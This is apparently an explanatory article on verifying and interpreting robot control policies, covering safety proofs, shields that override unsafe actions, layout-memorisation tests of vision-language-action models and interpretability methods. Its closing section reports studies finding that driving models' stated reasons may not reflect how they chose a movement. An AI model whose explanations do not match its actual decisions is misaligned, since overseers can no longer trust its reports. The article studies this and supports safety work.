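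They tested the method on block stacking, sliding tiles, a racing game on a grid and a simple transport problem. The networks received the state as numbers, not as a picture. People also had to supply the yes-or-no questions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this among the method's main limitations, along with its need for a formal model and access to the network's weights. Too few questions make the groups large and each search slow, while too many make the number of groups grow exponentially.

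A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this choice:

1. The program starts without any questions, so all states are in one group.
2. It looks for a path through the groups that leads to an unsafe state. If there isn't one, the policy is safe.
3. If there is one, the program looks for a matching run of real states and checks whether the network would choose each action in it. If so, the policy is unsafe.
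4. Otherwise, the program adds a question that separates a state where the network chooses differently from one where it would follow the path, and goes back to step 2.

In their tests, no other approach proved any policy safe, although an established general-purpose program was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) continued the work on choosing questions that suit the policy. *VESPA* (2026) cites a 2024 version for policies made of many decision trees.

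These problems are small by the standards of robotics. One of the 2022 benchmarks was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. The ordinary puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements, which a computer can list in moments. The method is more useful when a problem has too many states to list but a few questions are enough for a proof, as in the battery example.

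### A boundary the robot cannot cross

A barrier certificate avoids calculating where the robot goes. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for it:

```
B > 0         in every unsafe state
B ≤ 0         in every starting state
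dB/dt < 0     wherever B = 0
```

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the robot would have to pass through a state where B is zero. But B is falling there, so the robot moves back to the safe side.

In a continuous version of the earlier example, the robot's velocity at position x is −0.5 × max(0, x). It starts between 0 and 1, and positions between 2 and 3 are unsafe. The function B = x − 1.5 is a valid certificate because it is at most −0.5 at the start, at least 0.5 in the unsafe region, and falls at a rate of 0.75 at x = 1.5, where it is zero. This proves the robot is safe forever, not just for a certain number of steps.

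Finding such a function by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers train a network to be B. Most train it on sampled states and then have a verification program search for a state that violates a condition. If the program finds one, they add it to the training data and start again. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two steps. Instead of checking B at individual points, they calculate bounds on it over whole regions, and training minimises this quantity:

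```
max(0, ε − lowest B in the unsafe region)
   +  max(0, highest B in the starting region)
   +  for each piece of the boundary:  max(0, highest dB/dt + ε)
```

Here ε is a small positive number. Suppose training starts with B = x − 0.5. The first and third terms are zero, but B reaches 0.5 in the starting region, so the total is 0.5. Training then shifts the function to the right until the total reaches zero at B = x − 1. Because the bounds cover every state in each region, a total of zero proves that B is valid. Overly conservative bounds may keep the total above zero even when B is valid.

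The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems. The largest had nine state variables and took about a second. On a system with eight variables, an older program that alternates between training and checking took 48 seconds on average and succeeded in eight runs out of ten. However, the systems were sets of equations, not robots with a learned policy, and the certificate networks the researchers compared had only about ten units. Their simplest design always worked for a linear system with four variables but never for a more complicated system with two.

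### Replacing unsafe actions

While the robot is running, a shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that could break the rule, whereas a runtime monitor only gives a warning. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, the talk that preceded the 2022 paper, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) mention early shields from 2017 by the groups of Könighofer and Alshiekh.

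A shield needs the current state, a model of what each action can lead to, and a way to recognise safe states. Recognising safe states is difficult because a state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) defines a state as safe if at least one policy can avoid failure from there. If the delivery robot has charge for three moves and is five moves from its station, it is still running, but no policy can get it there. The shield has to block the earlier move that made failure unavoidable.

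On the grid, the shield can choose the permitted action with the highest score. Suppose the robot has enough charge for four moves and is four moves from the station. The network gives "right" a score of 3.1, "up" 2.8 and "left" 2.5, but only "left" leads towards the station. The shield rejects "right" and "up", so the robot goes left.

For continuous movement, a shield can use a *control barrier function*. The usual convention reverses the sign, so that B is zero or more in safe states. In the version that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, tested, at least one available action must satisfy this condition wherever B is zero or more:

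```
dB/dt  ≥  −B
```

B may therefore fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but only slowly when it is close. The shield lets an action through if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If B is the distance in metres minus 0.5, the condition limits the robot's speed towards the person to B metres per second. At a distance of 2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 0.8 metres, if the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, the shield reduces it to 0.3.

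The shield doubles the time the robot takes to get from 2 metres to 0.6 metres. At a steady 1 metre per second this would take 1.4 seconds, but with the shield it takes 2.8 seconds, because the robot has to slow down after the first half metre. An engineer could choose a less cautious function, but only if the robot can brake hard enough.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption about how the person moves. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot must back away at the same speed once they are 0.5 metres apart. If it can reverse only at 0.5 metres per second, no permitted action exists and B is not a valid control barrier function. A better function wouldn't help, because the robot can't keep its distance from someone who walks faster than it can retreat. The engineer would need a weaker rule, such as requiring the robot to stand still whenever a person is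 within 0.5 metres.

When B is a trained network, someone has to check that a suitable action exists everywhere in the safe region. Vertovec and colleagues do this by putting straight-line bounds on B and its slope, and splitting the regions where the result is unclear. Checking their largest network, which had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units and over 65,000 weights, took 145 seconds on a modest graphics card, while an older solver ran out of time. Another network with only two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required three million regions, so here too the difficulty depends on the system as well as the network.

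### A small guard for a large network

Critics object that none of this comes close to the robot models in use today. The figures support them:

| Method | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Akinwande and colleagues, 2026 | 6 state variables proved safe |
| Predicate abstraction | Vinzent and colleagues, 2022 | 8-puzzle |
| Barrier certificates | Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2026 | 9 state variables |
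| Control barrier functions for shields | Vertovec and colleagues, 2025 | Barrier network with over 65,000 weights |

With 5 billion weights, π0.7 is about 75,000 times as large as the barrier network in the last row, and it works from camera images instead of a few state variables. Faster programs are unlikely to close this gap soon if the computation required can double with each additional unit. Manganaris and colleagues also note that most demonstrations of reachability analysis for neural policies have used small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, with very accurate models.

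The best reply is that nobody has to verify the 5 billion weights. The proof for the robot and the person refers only to the distance, the speed and the shield's rule, so it would be the same whether π0.7 or a random number generator chose the speed. Physical Intelligence could retrain the model every week without anyone repeating the proof. But the shield would have to check every command, not just each chunk of 50. If it changed a command, the rest of the chunk would no longer fit the robot's position, so the engineer might have to request a new chunk.

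This reply is convincing for rules about speed, force, distance or forbidden areas, because the shield can check them using only a few measured quantities. But a proof about the distance to a person assumes that the measured distance is right, which is much harder to ensure with a camera.

The model of the robot's surroundings can be just as hard to obtain. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that learn the safe region from simulated experience, without a written model. Such methods have helped robots avoid collisions in more complex settings. However, a learned boundary is only an approximation until someone verifies it, and verifying it again requires a model.

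Many household rules can't be reduced to a short list of quantities. To enforce "Don't put a fork in the blender", a shield would have to recognise forks, and to enforce "Don't tear the shirt", it would need a model of how cloth stretches. A shield also can't make a robot competent. It could keep π0.7 from hitting anyone in the kitchen, but the robot might still fail to get the sweet potato into the air fryer. An engineer who adopts this approach would still have to test whether the robot does its job, and would use proofs for the few failures that must never happen.

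## Whether policies trained on images learn the task or the training layout

A shield can stop a robot from hurting anyone, but the robot's usefulness depends on what its policy learned from the demonstrations. The delivery network whose target was always at the right-hand edge could have learned the task or just the layout, and only moving the target would show which. Moving it creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

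If policies mostly learn the layout, people who judge robots by their behaviour can rely on a test result only for scenes arranged much like the one tested. A household robot would need a new trial whenever someone rearranged the kitchen. Planning researchers would have a strong argument for schemas, whose variables can stand for any cell, although the network that reads the picture might have learned the layout too. Interpretability researchers would have the practical job of finding memorised positions in a network before they cause a failure. A proof about distance and speed would still hold.

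If policies learn the task, the argument for training end to end becomes much stronger, and symbolic models lose one of their main advantages, though people could still read them. Interpretability researchers could hope that a feature for "bowl" means the same thing in a different kitchen. Proofs would still be necessary, because a policy that has learned the right task can fail once in ten thousand attempts.

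### Older cases

In 2017, Groshev and colleagues trained a network on pictures of Sokoban levels, using a planner's solutions as demonstrations. The network could solve new levels, including some larger than those in training. The training levels had walls and boxes in different places, so memorising one layout would not have helped.

Two years later, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described *causal confusion* in imitation learning, where extra information in the picture can make a policy worse. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings very well, so the network may never learn to brake for pedestrians.

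Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is normally at the right end of the level. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this much less often when they had placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

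### Moving the objects

Much of the current evidence comes from LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tabletop tasks divided into four suites of ten. In the Object suite the robot puts groceries into a basket, and in the Goal suite it pursues ten goals in the same scene. Engineers usually train a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on, with the objects at most a few centimetres from their usual places during testing. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

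In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same trained models on modified tests. They varied the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, with 50 runs per task. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0, the first model in Physical Intelligence's series, succeeded 0% of the time. π0.5 did best on the Goal suite, where it succeeded 38% of the time. When the researchers gradually increased the displacement, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

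One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing into the basket. In individual runs, when the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing.

Moving the bottle is a fairer test than removing it or giving a gibberish instruction. When the bottle moves, the instruction and the goal stay the same, and a person would just reach somewhere else. No demonstration showed the robot what to do when the bottle is missing or the instruction is gibberish, so it is unclear what the right response would have been. LIBERO-PRO's separate scores for each kind of change are therefore useful. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) notes that they help show whether a policy copes mainly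 with new appearances, wording, positions or tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of two of the models.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera moved | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm starts in another position | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Objects moved or added | 70.4% | 77.1% |
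| Instruction reworded | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Different lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Different background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Noise in the images | 79.4% | 76.7% |

π0 scored 70.4% in LIBERO-Plus with "objects moved or added" but 0% in LIBERO-PRO. The LIBERO-Plus category combines runs with extra objects on the table, which π0 mostly ignored, and runs with a moved target, which lowered its success rate much more. The two benchmarks probably also moved objects by different distances. A good "layout" score can therefore hide failures on moved targets, which matter most for judging whether a policy has learned the task or the training layout.

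The low scores for a new starting position are ambiguous. A policy would fail there if it replayed a memorised movement, or if it could locate the object but had never been trained to reach it from that position.

The models do use their cameras, since success dropped to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the images. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. These policies may tend to go to roughly the usual place and then use the close-up view to complete the task.

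### Training on varied layouts

The models in these tests had trained on narrow layouts, so the results can't show whether wider training would have helped. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained models separately for each degree of variation. In their simulation, an arm receives an instruction to grasp one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker or a Rubik's cube. At first each object stays within its own small region of the table. The regions then grow, and finally any object can be anywhere. The results for SmolVLA, over 100 runs each, were:

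| Area where an object can be | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Hand ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole table (35 × 50 cm) | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Another of their experiments tested new combinations of object and region. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the researchers kept the other two for the test. For example, the training data included the mug and the back corner, but not the mug in the back corner. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of runs with familiar pairs and 0% with new pairs. The hand came within 5 cm of the right object in 100% of runs with familiar pairs and 2% with new pairs. These small regions were no harder to reach than before, so this result is stronger evidence of a learned layout than the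 drop in the table.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that such policies learn how to grasp but not which object to grasp. Their results only partly support this. When objects could be anywhere, SmolVLA rarely grasped any object. Even with a single object on the table, it succeeded only 15% of the time. It apparently had trouble finding objects as well as choosing between them.

The researchers also increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000, with objects anywhere on the table. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 2% to 1%, and π0.5's rose from 4% to 6%. The training may have been too short to show whether more data helps. The default was 30,000 steps of 128 samples, or 3.84 million samples. Each demonstration lasts 2.5 seconds and has 20 commands per second, so 100,000 demonstrations contain 5 million possible samples. If the researchers kept the default, the training didn't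 cover the larger set even once. They also trained only π0.5's action expert and didn't change the backbone that processes images and instructions. Training the whole network for longer could have given a different result.

### Copying activations from one task into another

A stress test can show that a policy fails, but not what the policy computes when it does. Grant, Zhao and Wang looked inside the networks in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their main experiment extends activation patching to complete runs:

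1. The robot successfully carries out task A, and the researchers record the activations of two late layers of the action expert at every step.
2. They set up a different scene and give the instruction for task B.
3. At every step of the new run, they replace the activations of those two layers with the recorded ones.
4. They compare the robot's movement with its normal movements in tasks A and B.

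The researchers reasoned that if the activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If the activations represent a stored movement, the robot should go to where the cup was in the old scene.

To compare two movements, they used the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the movements have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

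```
difference  =  cos(movement, movement in A)  −  cos(movement, movement in B)
```

Suppose task A requires moving right and task B requires moving forwards. If the robot moves 4 cm right and 3 cm forwards, its movement has a similarity of 0.8 to A's direction and 0.6 to B's. The difference is 0.2, so the movement counts as following A. If the difference is between −0.05 and 0.05, the researchers count the movement as a tie and exclude it. The *override rate* is the share of the remaining cases that follow A.

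| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

With ties included, any difference above zero counts as following A. Including ties doesn't visibly change the result for π0.5, where they made up only 0.3% of steps over 1,968 runs, but X-VLA's high rate depends on leaving them out. The two figures marked "hand velocity" use the velocity of the robot's hand instead of its commands, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

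Injecting random numbers of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of about 50%, because a meaningless movement is as likely to resemble A as B. The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are therefore barely above chance, but this doesn't necessarily mean that these two models have learned their tasks better. In SmolVLA, the researchers could replace only part of what each layer passes on, so some of the original signal survived.

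The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. After training on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary runs. In one test, they instructed the arm to put a soft toy into a bowl but injected activations from a block-stacking run, and it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they instructed it to stack the blocks and injected activations from a soft-toy run, it put the toy into the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. The failures began when it couldn't grasp the toy. Without an injection, the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do.

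The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 cm and injected the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. It closed its gripper on air or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for that conclusion than its numbers make it seem. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and the researchers replaced the output of the last two. Nothing after those layers takes in the camera image again. The researchers found that the network then produces exactly the recorded command if it also starts from the same random values, and they reused those values on the real arm. The arm went to the old position because it received the old commands. Even with a policy that finds objects perfectly, if someone recorded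 its commands, moved the cup and played them back, the gripper would close where the cup used to be.

The runs without an injection are better evidence of what the policy learned. When given the instruction for the recorded task, the same policy reached for the moved object, although the researchers don't give a success rate for these runs. So it used the current camera image to decide where to go, at least for displacements of this size. But after an injected recording ended, the policy repeated fragments of its training tasks at their usual positions, so it had also learned something about the layout.

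A similar problem affects their test of whether more data helps. They trained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations of the Goal tasks, and the robot followed the injected task in all 54 runs at each data size. If the copied layers determine the commands, the amount of training data can hardly change this rate. The measure is also lenient, since 70 to 83% of runs still counted as following task A when the researchers injected the recorded steps in random order.

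Changing the network earlier, in the backbone, is more informative because the later layers can still respond to the current picture. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words in a scene where ten tasks were possible, and the robot did the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. When they also added a fixed list of numbers, derived from runs with the real instruction, to an early layer of the backbone, the robot succeeded in 113 of 150. Random numbers of the same size led to 6 successes, and numbers for another task led to 2. This confirms the earlier patching result that the backbone contains a signal for the task. But the researchers derived and tested the signal in the same scene, so it could represent either "the bowl" or "the thing at the back left". They could have distinguished between these by moving the bowl before adding the signal.

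### What the instruction changes

A policy that has learned a layout might not need an instruction at all. The same researchers measured success with the right instruction and with an empty one:

| Model | Object suite, right instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, right instruction | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
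| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks use the same scene, so the policy can't tell from the image what to do. In the Object suite, the image largely reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction. Policies seem to learn to use the instruction where the training data makes it necessary. Models differ, though, and SmolVLA failed in all 500 runs of the Object tasks when the instruction was empty.

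A policy's success with reworded instructions can be misleading. Fei and colleagues found that one policy succeeded because it was largely insensitive to the wording of any instruction. When they changed the object the robot was asked to fetch, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the researchers also put "do not" in front of the instruction. π0.5 carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 for the normal instruction. This is weak evidence about layouts, because if the demonstrations contained no negative instructions, training gave the network no reason to treat "do not" as important, and it could make this mistake in any layout. The result is still alarming for operators, who might well say "Don't put the bowl on the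 stove" and expect the robot to obey.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi reached a more favourable view of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways, using synonyms, broader terms such as "fruit" for "apple", reversed directions, objects that weren't in the scene, and an empty instruction. They then measured how much each layer's information about the instruction affected the error in the predicted movement, using activation patching or gradient-based estimates of its effect.

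Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to instructions that named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one, which is consistent with the robot picking up soup instead of salad dressing.

The results for π0.5 are less certain. The gradient estimates showed no significant correlation with the effects of actually copying the activations, and for reversed directions the two had opposite signs. Wulff and Cangelosi also did not run a real or simulated robot. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they can show that "left" and "right" affect the computation, but not that the robot would move in the correct direction. This is compatible with the failures in complete runs, because a word can change a movement slightly without changing which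 object the robot picks up.

### How far better training can repair the failures

Defenders of end-to-end training object that these studies mostly test models after fine-tuning on small, repetitive sets of demonstrations. If the soup is always within a few centimetres of the same place, no learning method could tell from those demonstrations whether the engineers meant the soup or the place. π0.5 was trained on much broader data before fine-tuning, which may be why it did better than the others when the objects moved. Fine-tuning may also damage what a model learned earlier. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Huang and colleagues saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail on a real robot when objects moved, and attributed the failure to changes in its vision encoder.

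Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its average success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The added variety largely solved the problem of a moved camera, raising success from 55.6% to 92.8%. It helped less with moved or added objects, where success rose from 68.7% to 77.6%, and with a new starting position for the arm, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

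Policies trained on images can score well from new starting positions, so the earlier low score did not reflect a limit of learning from images. *ΔWAM* (2026), published in October, reports 96.2% for that change and 87.8% on average, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5. Its method also trains the network to predict what the camera will see. The paper does not claim to solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene, which matter most in a new kitchen.

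Some failures need very little data to repair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tested π0.5 with new camera positions, where it succeeded 48.5% of the time. They then left the whole network unchanged and inserted one small correction after the vision encoder:

```
corrected feature  =  (1 + γ) × feature  +  β
```

Each image token has 2,048 features, and each feature has its own γ and β, so only 4,096 numbers need to be learned. Training them on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint raised success to 87.1%. A larger correction with 4.7 million numbers raised it to 90.8%, about the same as a standard method that trains 467 million. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy had kept the skills needed for the tasks and that the new viewpoint had only distorted its visual input.

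That is convincing for cameras, but it is weak evidence about layouts. Moving the camera leaves the soup in the same place on the table, so a policy that had memorised where to reach could recover once the correction made the picture look familiar again. The other changes they tested, to lighting, textures and image noise, don't move the objects either. In the trials by Gao and colleagues, robustness to visual changes barely predicted robustness to other kinds of change, which is another reason not to generalise from this result.

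The best evidence that policies can learn more than a layout comes from larger models. π0.7 put rubbish into the dish bin on request although every demonstration had done the opposite, and GEN-1.5 used a dustpan after a demonstration with a brush. Memorised positions do not easily explain either result. But both models were trained on large private datasets, so nobody outside the companies can check how similar the closest training example was. Grant, Zhao and Wang consider it an open question whether π0.7 combines skills or has memorised more movements.

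### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether more data would fix the problem or whether it is inherent in the method, researchers would have to vary the number of layouts while keeping the number of demonstrations constant. They could train four copies of one pretrained model on 10,000 demonstrations each, drawn from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 layouts respectively. They should train the whole network until the results stop improving. Every training set would leave out the same pairs of object and place, as in the study by Emukpere and colleagues. The researchers would then test each copy on those pairs, without changing its activations.

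If success with the missing pairs approaches success with the familiar ones as the number of layouts grows, the problem is in the data. If it levels off far below that, even with larger networks, a limit of the method is the more likely explanation. That result wouldn't rule out a different network doing better, as the scores for new starting positions show. Another copy of the policy that receives the objects' positions as numbers would help locate the fault. If it succeeds with the missing pairs while the others fail, the difficulty is getting the positions from the image. If it fails too, the cause is more likely how the policy learns from demonstrations.

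The number of layouts a network needs to train on also matters. On the delivery robot's five-by-five grid, one package and one target can be arranged in 625 ways, two packages and a target in 15,625, and three packages and a target in 390,625. If a network needs examples of a fixed share of these arrangements, more data would solve the problem in principle, but nobody could collect enough for a real kitchen. If it needs only enough examples to cover each object and each place separately, the number required grows far more slowly, and companies that already record robots at work could probably collect them.

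## Whether explanations match what the network computes

A heat map that is brightest on the soup tin doesn't show whether the robot is fetching the soup or just reaching for the spot where the tin usually sits. As in the layout tests, the engineer has to move the tin to find out.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the decision. Researchers test this by changing the thing the explanation identifies, running the policy again and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If the delivery robot supposedly chose "pick" because a package lay in its cell, erasing the package from the picture should stop it from picking, but repainting the floor should not. A good test also includes a control, a change of similar size that should make no difference, because a policy may react to any disturbance.

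Greydanus and colleagues could trust their maps of the hint pixels because they had planted the hints themselves. Usually nobody knows the cause beforehand.

### Heat maps

In the best-known early test, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. This gradually erased what the networks had learned, so maps meant to explain it should have changed too. Maps from simple gradients did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are erased can't explain what the network learned, however sensible it looks. Passing the test proves little, though, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about a particular decision.

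Two years later, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested saliency maps of policies that play Atari games, using versions of the games in which they could move or change single objects. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, earlier researchers had seen the maps highlight a tunnel through the bricks and concluded that the policy had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighted area mostly didn't move with it, so it seemed to depend more on the location than on the tunnel. In Amidar, they altered the displayed score in different ways. The alterations harmed the policy's play to different degrees, but the maps looked similar. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but don't establish explanations.

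Gradient methods still need such checks, as Wulff and Cangelosi's mismatched results for π0.5 showed.

### Information the network doesn't use

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang gave robot models several kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet OpenVLA-OFT put the groceries into the basket almost as reliably without an instruction as with one, and π0.5 carried out the action even when the instruction said "do not".

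The 99% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because an empty instruction is easy to tell from a full sentence. Huang and colleagues blamed the vision encoder for π0.5's failures with moved objects. Grant, Zhao and Wang disagree, arguing from the probe result that the policy still represents the situation correctly and that the fault lies later, where the network produces the movement. But a probe that recognises the kind of instruction can't show whether the network still locates the soup in the image. A probe for the soup's position, fitted before and after fine-tuning, would be a better test.

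An engineer can turn a probe into an intervention by removing the information it reads. With probe weights w and activations x, the calculation is:

```
new x  =  x  −  w × (w · x) / ‖w‖²
```

If the probe's weights w are (3, 4) and the activations x are (2, 1), then w · x is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so subtracting (10/25)w from x gives new activations of 0.8 and −0.6. The probe's output is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and the same subtraction would make it 0 for any starting activations. If the robot still behaves as before, it wasn't relying on this information in this form, though the network might have another copy elsewhere.

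### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

An accurate sparse autoencoder can also mislead. For example, averaging over an action chunk stopped π0.5 from working. Grant, Zhao and Wang ran the same test on five models, replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction of either each action token separately or the average of all the tokens.

| Model | Success, token by token | Success, averaged |
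|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

π0.5 has 50 action tokens, one for each command in the coming chunk. Imagine an activation that is −1 for the 25 commands that approach the bowl and +1 for the 25 that grasp it. Its average is 0. An autoencoder can reproduce that 0 perfectly, but when the researchers write 0 back into all 50 positions, the network no longer knows which commands should close the gripper. Why X-VLA did better with averages is unclear.

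Information the robot needs can also be lost without averaging. The original OpenVLA chooses the numbers in a command one at a time, each from 256 possible values. Its autoencoders also scored well, with an R² between 0.87 and 0.96, but success fell to 0% at every layer except the last. A small error can change which value the model chooses, and later choices depend on earlier ones.

The result for averages also depends on how the researchers write the reconstruction back. Instead of replacing the activations, they can add only the difference that an edit makes:

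```
replacement:   new x  =  reconstruction
residual:      new x  =  x  +  (edited reconstruction − unedited reconstruction)
```

According to the paper, the collapse disappeared with residual writing on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, although the last two had not collapsed in the comparison above. Residual writing is useful for editing features without breaking the robot, but its success is not evidence that the features are complete. Without edits, the bracket in the formula above is zero, so the network gets its own activations back, including whatever the autoencoder missed.

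A feature's name has to be tested separately. When the researchers switched off single features, it had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. The names could still be right in those cases, since the network may store the same concept in several features. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of these edits cut success by half or more, but even a large effect doesn't prove that a name is right. If switching off a "bowl" feature also stops the robot from opening a drawer, the feature probably isn't about bowls. Grant, Zhao and Wang acknowledge that some of their named features are general components of movement.

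Interventions can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. When the researchers copied activations from one task into another at one layer of π0.5, only 0.4% of the copied activations fell within the range that covered 95% of ordinary ones. Random numbers at least as far outside that range did not make the model perform the task the activations came from, so distance alone can't explain why the copied activations did.

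### Driving models that give reasons

Some policies generate a few sentences before each movement, for example that the light is red and the car should stop. People can read this text without interpreting the network's activations, but it may not explain the movement, because the network might generate the text and choose the movement separately.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate two properties that people easily confuse. Reasoning is functional if it improves the policy's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy reached its decision. Suppose a car changes lanes and gives as its reason that a fallen tree blocks the road. If someone edits the tree out of the picture, a car with faithful reasoning should stay in its lane. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. In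 simplified form, their condition is:

```
p( movement | do(reason = new reason), picture )  =  p( movement | new reason )
```

Here "do" means that someone has overwritten the reason instead of waiting for the policy to produce it. The image doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the condition allows it to affect the movement only through the words of the reason. This condition is stricter than most people would want. "Stop at the line" doesn't give the distance to the line, and a car that gets the distance from its camera can still be stopping for the stated reason.

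Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train for their condition directly, so they train a critic that checks whether the scene, the reasons and the movement agree. A faithful policy would pass these checks, but so would a policy that chooses its movement first and then writes reasons to match. Their trained policy was 1.6 times as responsive to edited scenes as a leading policy, which is better evidence of faithfulness than the critic's score.

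One reason to doubt that a model's explanations match its computation is that it may have learned them from justifications written after the fact. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a training set of about 50,000 driving scenes and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for each after showing it the path the human driver took. Training without this reasoning changed driving quality only slightly, while training without the car's own speed, past positions and route changed it a great deal. A model that received only that information as text, with no images or reasoning, did as well as the full model or better.

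This shows that the models could drive without the reasoning, but not that a model trained to reason plans without using its reasoning, because Song and colleagues compared separately trained models. Testing that requires altering the reasoning text in a trained model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) did this by giving driving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent movements. The study concludes that these models produce their reasoning alongside the path, not before it.

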